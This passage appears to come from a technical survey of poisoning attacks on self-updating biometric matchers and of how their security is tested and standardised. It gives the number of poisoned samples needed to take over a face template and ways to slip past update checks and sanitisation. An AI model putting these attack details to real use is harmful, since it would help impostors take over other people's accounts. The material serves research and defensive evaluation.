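The attacker wants to move the template a distance D towards their own face. The best sample lies on the straight line between the template and the attacker's face, at the edge of the update region. It moves the template by r/n. Kloft and Laskov (2010) proved this in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* for a network intrusion detector that averages its data in the same way.

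If the system uses a fixed window, n never changes and every sample moves the template equally far. The attacker then needs

nD/r samples.

If the system keeps all samples, n grows and the steps shrink. After i samples the template has moved by r/(n + 1) + r/(n + 2) + … + r/(n + i), which is at most r·ln(1 + i/n). The attacker therefore needs at least

n(exp(D/r) − 1) samples.

With n = 10 and D = 2r, the formulas give 20 and about 64. The second figure is a lower bound, and adding up the individual steps gives 68.

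An attacker only has to shift the template far enough that their own face falls within the acceptance radius, which is larger than r if the acceptance threshold is lower. The table shows the number of samples needed when the attacker's face starts at a distance of 2r and n = 10.

| Aim | Distance to move the template | Fixed window | All samples kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the template | 2r | 20 | 68 |
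| Pass, if the acceptance radius is r | r | 10 | 19 |
| Pass, if the acceptance radius is 1.5r | 0.5r | 5 | 7 |

*Poisoning Adaptive Biometric Systems* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2012) applied these results to face templates, but its printed formulas use the update threshold θ where they should use the radius r. Kloft and Laskov's theorems measure the movement in units of the radius. The matcher's score is 1/(1 + distance), so a threshold of θ corresponds to a radius of r = 1/θ − 1. With θ = 0.5, r = 1 and D = 2, the printed version gives 40 samples for the fixed window instead of 20. It also implies that a stricter threshold speeds up the attack, when it actually slows it down.

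These counts assume that the victim does not log in during the attack. If the victim does, their samples pull the template back. Kloft and Laskov proved that, for a fixed window, an attacker who supplies a share ν of the updates can move the template by at most rν/(1 − ν) on average, however long the attack lasts. The attacker therefore needs at least a third of all updates to move it by 0.5r, and at least two thirds to move it by 2r. The proof assumes that the system keeps accepting the victim's samples, which becomes less likely as the template moves away from them.

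Changing which old sample the system discards doesn't help much. Kloft and Laskov found that the attacker's progress stays proportional to the number of samples whether the system drops the oldest sample, a random one, or the one most similar to the new sample.

### Printed faces and averaged templates

Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on 40 people, with 60 webcam photographs of each. Their matcher used principal component analysis, an older method that describes each face by its position along the main directions in which faces vary. Each template was the average of ten photographs. They set the acceptance threshold at a 1% false acceptance rate (FAR), and the update threshold so that no impostor in the validation data passed.

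The simulated attacker knew the whole system, including the victim's template, and could hold printouts of computed faces up to the camera. The experiment covered all 1,560 pairs of attacker and victim. With a fixed window, most attacks took 10 to 20 samples to replace the template. After only 5 samples, however, the system accepted the attacker's own face 10–20% of the time, while victims could log in almost as often as before. After 10 samples, the attacker's acceptance rate was near 50% for most victims, and the system accepted attackers more often than the victims themselves.

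When the system kept all samples, the attack took much longer, although the FAR still rose significantly after a few samples. Biggio and colleagues conclude that designers face a trade-off, because a template that adapts quickly to changes in its owner's appearance also adapts quickly to an attacker's samples. Enrolling more photographs also slows the attack, since templates averaged from five photographs needed half as many poisoned samples as those averaged from ten.

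A strict update threshold may be a poor compromise. In this test, genuine photographs triggered no updates for most users, so the system lost nearly all the benefit of adapting, yet the attack still worked. The absolute rates are weak evidence about current products, however, because this matcher accepted several users less than half the time even without an attack.

In *Pattern Recognition Systems under Attack* (Roli, Biggio and Fumera, 2013), the same group later considered an attacker who did not know the stored template and used a similar photograph in its place. The attack needed more fake faces than with full knowledge, but in the example shown, the attacker could get in with high probability after submitting half of them. The victim was soon locked out, which might reveal the attack. Storing several templates per person reduces this side effect. *Poisoning attacks to compromise face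 templates* (Biggio, Didaci and colleagues, 2013) reports that the attack also succeeds against several templates per person and against other matchers.

Recent work weakens the assumption that the attacker cannot learn the template. In *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results*, Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2026) rebuilt face templates from only the system's accept-or-reject decisions. Face images generated from these templates passed more than 98% of the time. *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?* (2026) cuts the number of queries by over 80%.

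Rahimi and colleagues' attacker has to inject many templates behind the sensor. Someone who has that access and has rebuilt a template can already log in as the victim. Poisoning could still be useful if they expected to lose the access, because afterwards they would need only their own face.

### Coloured glasses and deep embeddings

Lovisotto and colleagues make a similar objection to the Cagliari attacks. Someone who can get printed faces past a liveness check could simply use a picture of the victim every time. They instead study an attacker who wears glasses with a computed colour pattern on the frames, building on the attack by Sharif and colleagues in the previous section. This attacker has one photograph of the victim and does not know the template. The attacker wants the system to accept both the attacker and the victim, so that the victim has no reason to enrol again.

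The attacker computes a series of patterns, each moving their embedding closer to that of the victim's photograph. By practising on other people's photographs, they estimate which pattern is just close enough for the matcher to accept. The system adds the accepted sample to the template, which extends the accepted region towards the attacker, so the next pattern can resemble the victim less. The matcher accepted the estimated pattern about 80% of the time, which matters because repeated failures can lock the device.

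The test covered 1,000 attacker-victim pairs and three face networks. Each victim enrolled ten photographs, and the system kept all accepted samples and used the same threshold for acceptance and update. An attack succeeded if the matcher then accepted at least half of the attacker's photographs without glasses. The table gives the success rates against FaceNet embeddings. The last column gives the rates when the attacker computed the patterns on a different network.

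| How the matcher decides | 1 injection | 3 injections | 10 injections | 10 injections, by transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the average sample | 1% | 9% | 77% | 5–13% |
| One-class SVM | 6% | 35% | 81% | 6–14% |
| Distance to the nearest stored sample | 40% | 93% | 95% | 8–20% |

Lovisotto and colleagues summarise these and similar results by saying that attackers with full knowledge of the network succeed over 70% of the time with fewer than ten injections, while transferred attacks succeed around 15% of the time. Most transferred attacks failed because the attacker never produced a sample that the system would accept.

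Matching against the nearest stored sample is so risky because a new sample stored at the edge of the accepted region extends that region by a full radius, r, whereas averaging dilutes each new sample by a factor of n. If the attacker's face is at a distance of 2r from the only cluster of stored samples, one well-placed sample can be enough to get the attacker accepted, however many photographs the victim enrolled.

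Giving recent samples more weight also helped the attacker. For the averaging matcher, it raised the success rate after three injections from 9% to 55%.

The victims would have noticed little, because the system rejected them hardly more often than before. It also accepted other strangers only slightly more often. In the earlier fixed-window attacks, by contrast, the attacker's samples replaced the victim's. The researchers added the glasses to photographs digitally, so real frames, changing light and a liveness check could lower the success rates.

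### Telling an attack from a new beard

In 2015 Biggio's group proposed *template sanitisation*, which Russu describes in detail. The system keeps a copy of the template from k updates ago. If the template has since moved further than a set distance, the system restores that copy and can alert an administrator. An attack moves the template steadily in one direction, whereas genuine samples are supposed to vary at random and partly cancel out.

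With n = 10, r = 1 and k = 4, the fastest attack moves the template by 0.4 in four updates, so the limit must be below 0.4. In Russu's test with one attacker and one victim, the defence detected the attack after four poisoned samples and restored the template. Both acceptance rates stayed normal.

Russu acknowledges that an attacker can evade the check by taking smaller steps, but expects this to require many more samples. How many more depends on the limit. With a limit of 0.3, moving the template by 2r takes only 27 samples instead of 20. With a limit of 0.1 it takes 80, but the system would often undo honest updates, because four genuine samples that each lie half a radius from the template, in unrelated directions, typically move it by about 0.1.

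Lovisotto and colleagues point out that legitimate changes aren't random either. If someone grows a beard, all their new samples shift in the same direction, and a sanitisation check may discard the updates the system needs.

Kloft and Laskov suggest a different warning sign, the rejection of too many genuine samples. Their system then stops updating and returns to a safe state. This check would probably miss the attack with glasses, which barely affects the victim. A phone also has no spare set of its owner's samples for measuring the rejection rate.

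Lovisotto and colleagues built a detector that compares the directions of successive updates. It draws a line from the user's average to each new sample and calculates the cosine similarity between consecutive lines. The lines to poisoned samples all point towards the attacker, so their similarity is high. They compared poisoned samples with more than 1.1 million genuine updates, grouped by the kind of change in appearance. With FaceNet, the equal error rate was about 7% for changes in age, facial hair and pose, and 14% for glasses. Sunglasses were the hardest to distinguish from poisoning because they shift the embedding very consistently.

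Against the averaging matcher, the detector caught over 99% of attacks by the second injection, when the system still accepted the attacker less than 6% of the time. These figures have several limits:

- The overall equal error rate for FaceNet was 7.7%, so about one honest update in 13 would look like an attack.
- Two injections may be too many for a matcher that uses the nearest stored sample, since 40% of attacks on that FaceNet matcher had succeeded after one.
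- The test used consecutive poisoned samples. An attacker who waits for the victim to log in between injections would break up the suspicious pairs.
- The age test grouped photographs into three-year spans and shuffled them, so it did not reproduce the slow drift of a real template.

The BEZ study found a small decline in commercial face matchers, which suggests that a designer could update rarely, or ask users to enrol again, without losing much accuracy to ageing. A typing matcher needs updates more, and because its drift starts early and grows, honest changes could be harder to tell apart from an attack.

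A system can also limit poisoning without trying to detect it, by always keeping the enrolled samples. If these samples always make up half of the average, the attacker controls at most the other half, and the template can never move more than r from its starting point. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) found some support for this idea in image classifiers that learn a series of tasks, where stored examples from before the attack kept the model from drifting completely.

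### One poisoned photograph in a personal SVM

Some systems train a personal classifier on the user's embeddings instead of averaging them. *Exploring poisoning attacks against a face recognition system* (Garofalo, 2018) attacked two kinds of linear SVM that used 128-number embeddings from OpenFace, an open-source face network. A peer-reviewed version of this work appeared as *Fishy Faces* (Garofalo, Rimmer and colleagues, 2018).

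The attack follows the gradient method for poisoning SVMs described earlier, but rescales the poisoned embedding to length 1 after every step, as the network does with real embeddings. The attacker then needs a photograph that produces this embedding. Garofalo randomly changed small squares of an ordinary face image, keeping the changes that brought its embedding closer to the target.

A two-class SVM trained on 15 photographs of each of two people withstood a single poisoned point fairly well. The attack caused at most about ten errors on roughly 265 validation images. With 50 training images, poisoning 15% of them raised the error to 14%.

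The one-class SVM, which learns from the owner's photographs alone, was much more fragile. Its parameter ν limits the share of training images that may fall outside the accepted region. It also limits each image's influence, because the weights αᵢ add up to 1 and none can exceed 1/(νn), where n is the number of training images. The table compares this cap with the average error on test images after the attacker added one poisoned embedding.

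| ν | Training images | Largest possible weight of one image | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 30 | 67% | 3.3% | 40.1% |
| 0.05 | 90 | 22% | 2.2% | 15.5% |
| 0.10 | 50 | 20% | 2.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.20 | 30 | 17% | 3.5% | 6.3% |
| 0.20 | 90 | 6% | 1.5% | 1.8% |

The attack does less damage when the cap on each image's weight is lower. In the most vulnerable setting, one image could supply two thirds of the total weight, and the share of strangers' validation images that the SVM accepted rose from 0.7% to 43.6%. Most of this increase came from optimising the poisoned point. Adding another person's embedding without optimising it raised the test error only to 8.3%.

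The error rates in the table barely reflect the harm of a large ν, because nine of the ten people in each test were strangers and rejections of the owner therefore count for little. Setting ν = 0.2 allows up to a fifth of the owner's training photographs to fall outside the region. Garofalo recommends collecting more training images and lowering ν as their number grows. Tripling the images while cutting ν to a third leaves the cap on each image's weight unchanged.

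The photographs worked nearly as well as the computed embeddings. In one example with ν = 0.1 and 50 training images, the embedding raised the error to 23% and the photograph to 21%. Because that photograph began as a picture of the owner, a person checking the training data might well approve it.

Garofalo's attacker knew every training image and setting, and could add an image without the current classifier having to accept it first. The thesis itself calls this unrealistic. A self-updating system checks each sample, which seems to make a large difference. Lovisotto and colleagues' attacker had to pass this check every time, and succeeded against a one-class SVM on FaceNet embeddings in 6% of cases after one injection and 81% after ten.

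## How should the resistance of a biometric matcher be tested?

A matcher's published false acceptance rate (FAR) measures how often it accepts impostors who make no special effort. A larger test of the same kind would only measure that rate more precisely. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, therefore propose measuring how far performance falls as simulated attacks get stronger.

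### Error rates plotted against attack strength

A graph of these measurements is called a security curve. For a face matcher, the horizontal axis might show the largest change an attacker can make to each pixel. The tester sets the threshold on unaltered samples and then keeps it fixed, as an operator would. Impersonation attacks raise the FAR, while concealment attacks lower the genuine acceptance rate (GAR). The invented figures below compare two matchers.

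| Largest change per pixel (grey levels) | FAR under impersonation, A | FAR under impersonation, B | GAR under concealment, A | GAR under concealment, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.5% | 98.0% |
| 1 | 1% | 0.3% | 97% | 97% |
| 2 | 8% | 1% | 85% | 95% |
| 4 | 40% | 4% | 45% | 88% |
| 8 | 90% | 20% | 5% | 65% |

An ordinary accuracy test covers only the top row, where A is better because it accepts more genuine users at the same FAR. If attackers can change pixels by two levels or more, B is better on both measures. The operator then has to decide whether that protection is worth rejecting 2% of genuine attempts instead of 0.5%.

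Rankings of classifiers also reverse in real tests. Biggio and colleagues trained one-class SVMs with a Gaussian kernel on 20,000 normal network packets to detect intrusions. A narrow kernel (γ = 0.5) did slightly better than a wide one (γ = 0.01) on clean data. Once about 1% of the training packets were poisoned, the narrow kernel did worse, while the wide one hardly changed until the share passed 30%. The narrow kernel forms a separate peak around each training point, so every poisoned packet creates its own accepted area. But Yadav and colleagues found that narrow kernels were more robust to inputs crafted after training. A designer therefore needs a separate curve for each type of attack.

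Each point on a curve should reflect several attacks, because a real attacker can use whichever one works on a given photograph. If two attacks each succeed on 30% of photographs, together they may succeed on 30% to 60%. The chance of a successful attack also depends on how many attempts the system permits. An attacker with a 20% chance of success per attempt has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts.

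### A sequence of tests

In the 2014 framework, the tester starts with ordinary training and test sets and replaces only the samples that the attacker could control. Applied to a matcher, and combined with what earlier sections found about failed tests, this suggests the following sequence:

1. Write down the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, including the number of attempts and any access behind the sensor. Fix the threshold.
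2. Attack the matcher with full knowledge, using several methods and many starting points. Then remove the limit on changes. If the attack still fails, it is probably faulty.
3. Take away the attacker's knowledge one item at a time. Test attacks computed on a surrogate, and attacks that use only the feedback and number of queries that the deployed system allows.
4. Switch on the defences and design adaptive attacks against them.
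5. Attack enrolment, template updates and any training data from outside suppliers. After each accepted sample, measure how often the system accepts the attacker's unaltered trait, the victim and other strangers.
6. Measure the GAR on ordinary users with every defence switched on, along with delays and the share of honest template updates that the system blocks.

The test also needs enough attempts. If none of n independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. With 300 attempts, that limit is 1%, and supporting a claim that the rate is at most 0.01% would take about 30,000. Attempts that use many photographs of the same few people are not independent, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent attempts. The calculation applies only to the attacks in the test.

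Biggio and colleagues acknowledge that the results of their framework depend on the data used and that it gives only general guidance on how to simulate attacks, so testers still need to know the application well.

### Testing the whole chain

ANSSI and BSI, the French and German cybersecurity agencies, divide a remote identity check into capture, checks that the face and document are genuine, face matching, and a final decision. Testing each component separately can give a wrong estimate of the system's resistance to attack, because the same sample has to pass all of them.

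Suppose a liveness detector and a matcher each accept 10% of fake faces. If their results are independent, 1% of fakes get through both. If the most lifelike fakes tend to pass both checks, up to 10% get through. The two checks can also fail on different fakes, as in Le Roux's tests, where liveness checks rejected most of the patched faces that the matcher would have accepted. Testers should therefore send the same attacks through the complete system and record where each one fails.

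Errors on genuine users add up too. If the liveness detector wrongly rejects 2% of genuine users, the injection check 1% and the matcher 2%, the complete system accepts about 95% of them, assuming the errors are independent.

Improving one defence can also lead attackers to target another part of the system. Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard* reports a talk by Kévin Carta of CLR Labs, who explained that good liveness detectors easily recognise a face shown on a screen. This gives attackers a reason to bypass the camera and feed in a false video stream. According to slides from a 2025 NIST conference, injection preserves nearly all of the image's quality. It should therefore also preserve the small pixel changes in a crafted image, which might be lost if a camera filmed the image on a screen.

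A protected capture channel verifies that the data came from the real camera, which limits attackers mainly to physical attacks, such as wearing patterned glasses. If the channel fails, attackers may be able to send clean digital images to a liveness detector that has been tested only on screens and masks. A thorough test runs the attacks against the full system with every protection working, then repeats them with each protection disabled in turn to measure how much the others can stop.

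### When one fake trait is enough

Combining several traits seems safer, but how the system combines the scores determines whether an attacker has to fake them all. Suppose a face matcher and a fingerprint matcher each accept 95% of genuine attempts and 1% of strangers, independently, and an attacker fakes one trait and presents their own for the other.

| Rule | GAR | FAR, no fakes | FAR, one perfect fake | FAR, one fake that passes half the time |
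|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both matchers must accept | 90.3% | 0.01% | 0.95% | 0.5% |
| Either matcher may accept | 99.8% | 2.0% | 95% | 50.5% |

A perfect fake here means one that gets the same score as the victim's real trait would. Under the stricter rule, such a fake raises the false accept rate (FAR) 95-fold, to roughly that of the remaining matcher alone. Under the looser rule, the attacker needs to fool only the weaker matcher.

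Many systems combine the matchers' scores instead of their separate decisions. The likelihood-ratio rule calculates how many times more likely each score is for a genuine user than for an impostor, then multiplies these ratios. If a fake fingerprint's score is 10,000 times more likely for a genuine user and the attacker's own face score is 20 times less likely, the product is 500. A system with a threshold of 100 accepts the attacker even though the face doesn't match.

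Biggio and colleagues tested this rule in 2014 on face and fingerprint scores from 517 people. They simulated perfect fakes by replacing an impostor's score on one trait with a genuine user's score. With the system set to a GAR of 90% and a FAR of 0.1%, faking the face raised the FAR to about 10%, and faking the fingerprint raised it to about 70%. The difference probably arises because the rule gives more weight to the matcher that separates people better.

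Other rules penalize a low score on one trait more heavily. In *Security of Multimodal Biometric Systems against Spoof Attacks*, Akhtar (2012) shows how multiplying scores can work better than adding them. Suppose an attacker scores 0.9 with a fake fingerprint and 0.1 with their own face, while a genuine user scores 0.5 on both. Both people average 0.5, so any threshold on the average that accepts the user also accepts the attacker. Their products are 0.09 for the attacker and 0.25 for the user, so a threshold between those values accepts only the user. But a genuine user with an injured finger might score 0.1 on the fingerprint and 0.9 on the face, and the product rule would reject that person too.

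Perfect fakes make the danger look greater than it usually is. Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems*, examined real fakes and found that their scores generally fell between those of impostors and genuine users. They model a fake's score as

fake score = α × genuine score + (1 − α) × impostor score

where α varies randomly between 0 and 1 from one attempt to the next. A value of 1 represents a perfect fake, and 0 represents no improvement over an ordinary impostor. The table gives their results for six groups of fakes.

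| Fakes | Average α | Chance that α exceeds 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints, weakest group | 0.08 | 0.3% |
| Fingerprints, middle group | 0.23 | 12.3% |
| Fingerprints, strongest group | 0.40 | 35.7% |
| Faces, personal photographs and 3D masks | 0.38 | 0.01% |
| Faces, Print Attack collection | 0.78 | 89.8% |
| Faces, Photo Attack collection | 0.91 | 98.8% |

If every genuine score were 0.8, every impostor score 0.2 and the threshold 0.5, a fake would pass whenever α was at least 0.5, and the last column would give the fakes' success rate. The victims cooperated in making the two strongest face collections, but not the personal photographs. Each face collection covered only 17 to 50 people, and none of the matchers used modern embeddings, so current systems may give different figures.

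A tester can use the model without making any fakes. They replace the impostor scores on one trait with simulated ones and calculate the *spoof FAR*, the share of these simulated attacks that the system accepts. Varying the average and spread of α gives a range of results. The researchers report that this method reliably predicted how systems performed against newer fakes that were not used to build the model.

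Under the model's assumptions, a fake scores no better than a typical genuine sample, but an attacker who optimises an image against the matcher may be able to exceed that score. Crafted inputs therefore need separate tests.

The same study also calculates a *global FAR*, which averages over ordinary impostors and attackers who use fakes. If the FAR is 0.1%, the spoof FAR is 70% and one impostor in a hundred uses a fake, the global FAR is 0.8%. A designer can choose the combination rule that minimises this figure while keeping rejections of genuine users below a set limit. The result depends on a guess about how common attacks are. If a determined attacker has targeted a particular user, the spoof FAR is more relevant.

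### What current standards measure

Standards bodies divide attacks mainly by where they enter the system. ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers *presentation attacks*, in which someone shows a fake to the sensor. It rates a fake detector by the share of fakes it classifies as genuine and the share of genuine presentations it classifies as fakes. Neither rate measures whether the matcher would have accepted the fake as a particular victim, but the standard also allows tests of complete systems, which can measure this.

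The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) published CEN/TS 18099, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, in 2024. It covers *injection attacks*, in which someone feeds false data into the system behind the sensor. Laboratories also test whether the system correctly classifies legitimate users. According to the specification's 2026 Swedish edition, the tests exclude presentation attacks and the implementation of cryptographic mechanisms such as secure elements, so a system can pass even if nobody has tested the cryptography that protects its capture channel.

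The laboratory rates each injection attack by factors such as the time and expertise it requires. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* gives virtual webcams and emulators as examples of level 2 (Substantial) attacks. Level 3 (High) includes more demanding attacks. An attack's rating can fall as technology makes the attack easier, so one that was once too difficult for level 2 may later be included there.

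In February 2025 ETSI, a European standards body, published version 2.1.1 of TS 119 461, a specification for identity proofing that combines these tests. The table shows its main biometric requirements for providers that check people's identities remotely by comparing their faces with identity documents.

| Component | Required test | Outside laboratory | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation-attack detector | ISO/IEC 19989-3 security evaluation, plus regular tests under ISO/IEC 30107-3 | Yes, for the security evaluation | End of 2026, then at least every second year |
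| Injection-attack detector | CEN/TS 18099, level 2 or 3 depending on the assurance claimed | Yes | End of 2026, then at least every second year |
| Face matcher | Regular accuracy tests under ISO/IEC 19795-1 | Not specified | None stated |

Singal (2026) says in *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS* that the end-2026 deadline covers matcher performance, but ETSI's requirements for face matching contain no such date.

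ETSI lets each provider choose its own goals for error rates, provided they at least match industry best practice, and sets no maximum rates itself. The provider must meet its goals for missed fakes and false acceptances, but only "should" meet those for rejecting genuine users. ETSI also requires a limit on retries during face capture, which would slow attacks that need many attempts.

The deadline comes from ETSI, not directly from EU law. eIDAS is the EU regulation on electronic identification and trust services, such as issuing certificates for electronic signatures. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1566* (2025) adopts the ETSI specification for identity checks on people who receive qualified certificates, but applies only from 19 August 2027. It also requires providers of fully automated checks to base their targets for false acceptances and rejections on a risk analysis.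 Biometric Update's *EU publishes implementing act for remote EUDI wallet onboarding* reports that the EU also uses the ETSI specification to assess remote enrolment for its digital identity wallets.

None of ETSI's requirements for face capture and matching calls for testing with optimised perturbations or poisoning. A laboratory could use patterned glasses in a presentation test or inject a crafted image, but the system would pass or fail on whether it detected the attack, regardless of how the matcher would respond. The NIST conference slides show changes to the comparison software, the score and the reference database as separate points of attack, outside the scope of the presentation and injection standards. A system that updates its templates could therefore pass both kinds of test without anyone checking how an accepted fake changes the stored template.

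NIST's one-to-one face-recognition evaluation, which ETSI cites as an example of a best-practice benchmark, runs finished matchers on ordinary photographs and measures false matches and false non-matches. It does not test optimised perturbations or poisoning, so it would be unlikely to expose a backdoor. NIST has separate evaluations for detecting presentation attacks and *morphs*, photographs that blend two or more people's faces.

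A test could reasonably leave out optimised perturbations if an injection detector blocked every false video stream, because it would block the optimised images too. This reasoning does not cover wearable patterns, altered enrolment photographs or a detector that sometimes fails.

### Can a fixed test anticipate new attacks?

Standardised tests make results comparable and take the choice of attacks away from the vendor, who might otherwise choose attacks that are too weak, as many designers of neural-network defences did. They also expose products that fail against cheap, well-known attacks, which are the ones most attackers can use. Repeating the tests every two years lets laboratories add new attacks.

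If a matcher is tested against a known list of attacks, vendors can tune the product to that list. Biggio and colleagues argue in their 2016 study that testing one or a few known attacks is not enough, because new materials and techniques can produce scores unlike any in the test. In Deb's tests, for example, an ordinary detector did no better than guessing on two kinds of attack missing from its training.

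ETSI partly addresses this by requiring providers to keep their detectors up to date between laboratory tests. CEN's difficulty ratings also help, because a pass can then mean that the laboratory found no successful attack below a certain level of effort. Such a pass is more informative than one based on a fixed list of attacks, but it still depends on how well the laboratory searched. A buyer could ask for the standard certificate and also commission a test in which specialists who know the defences have a fixed time to design new attacks on the complete system.
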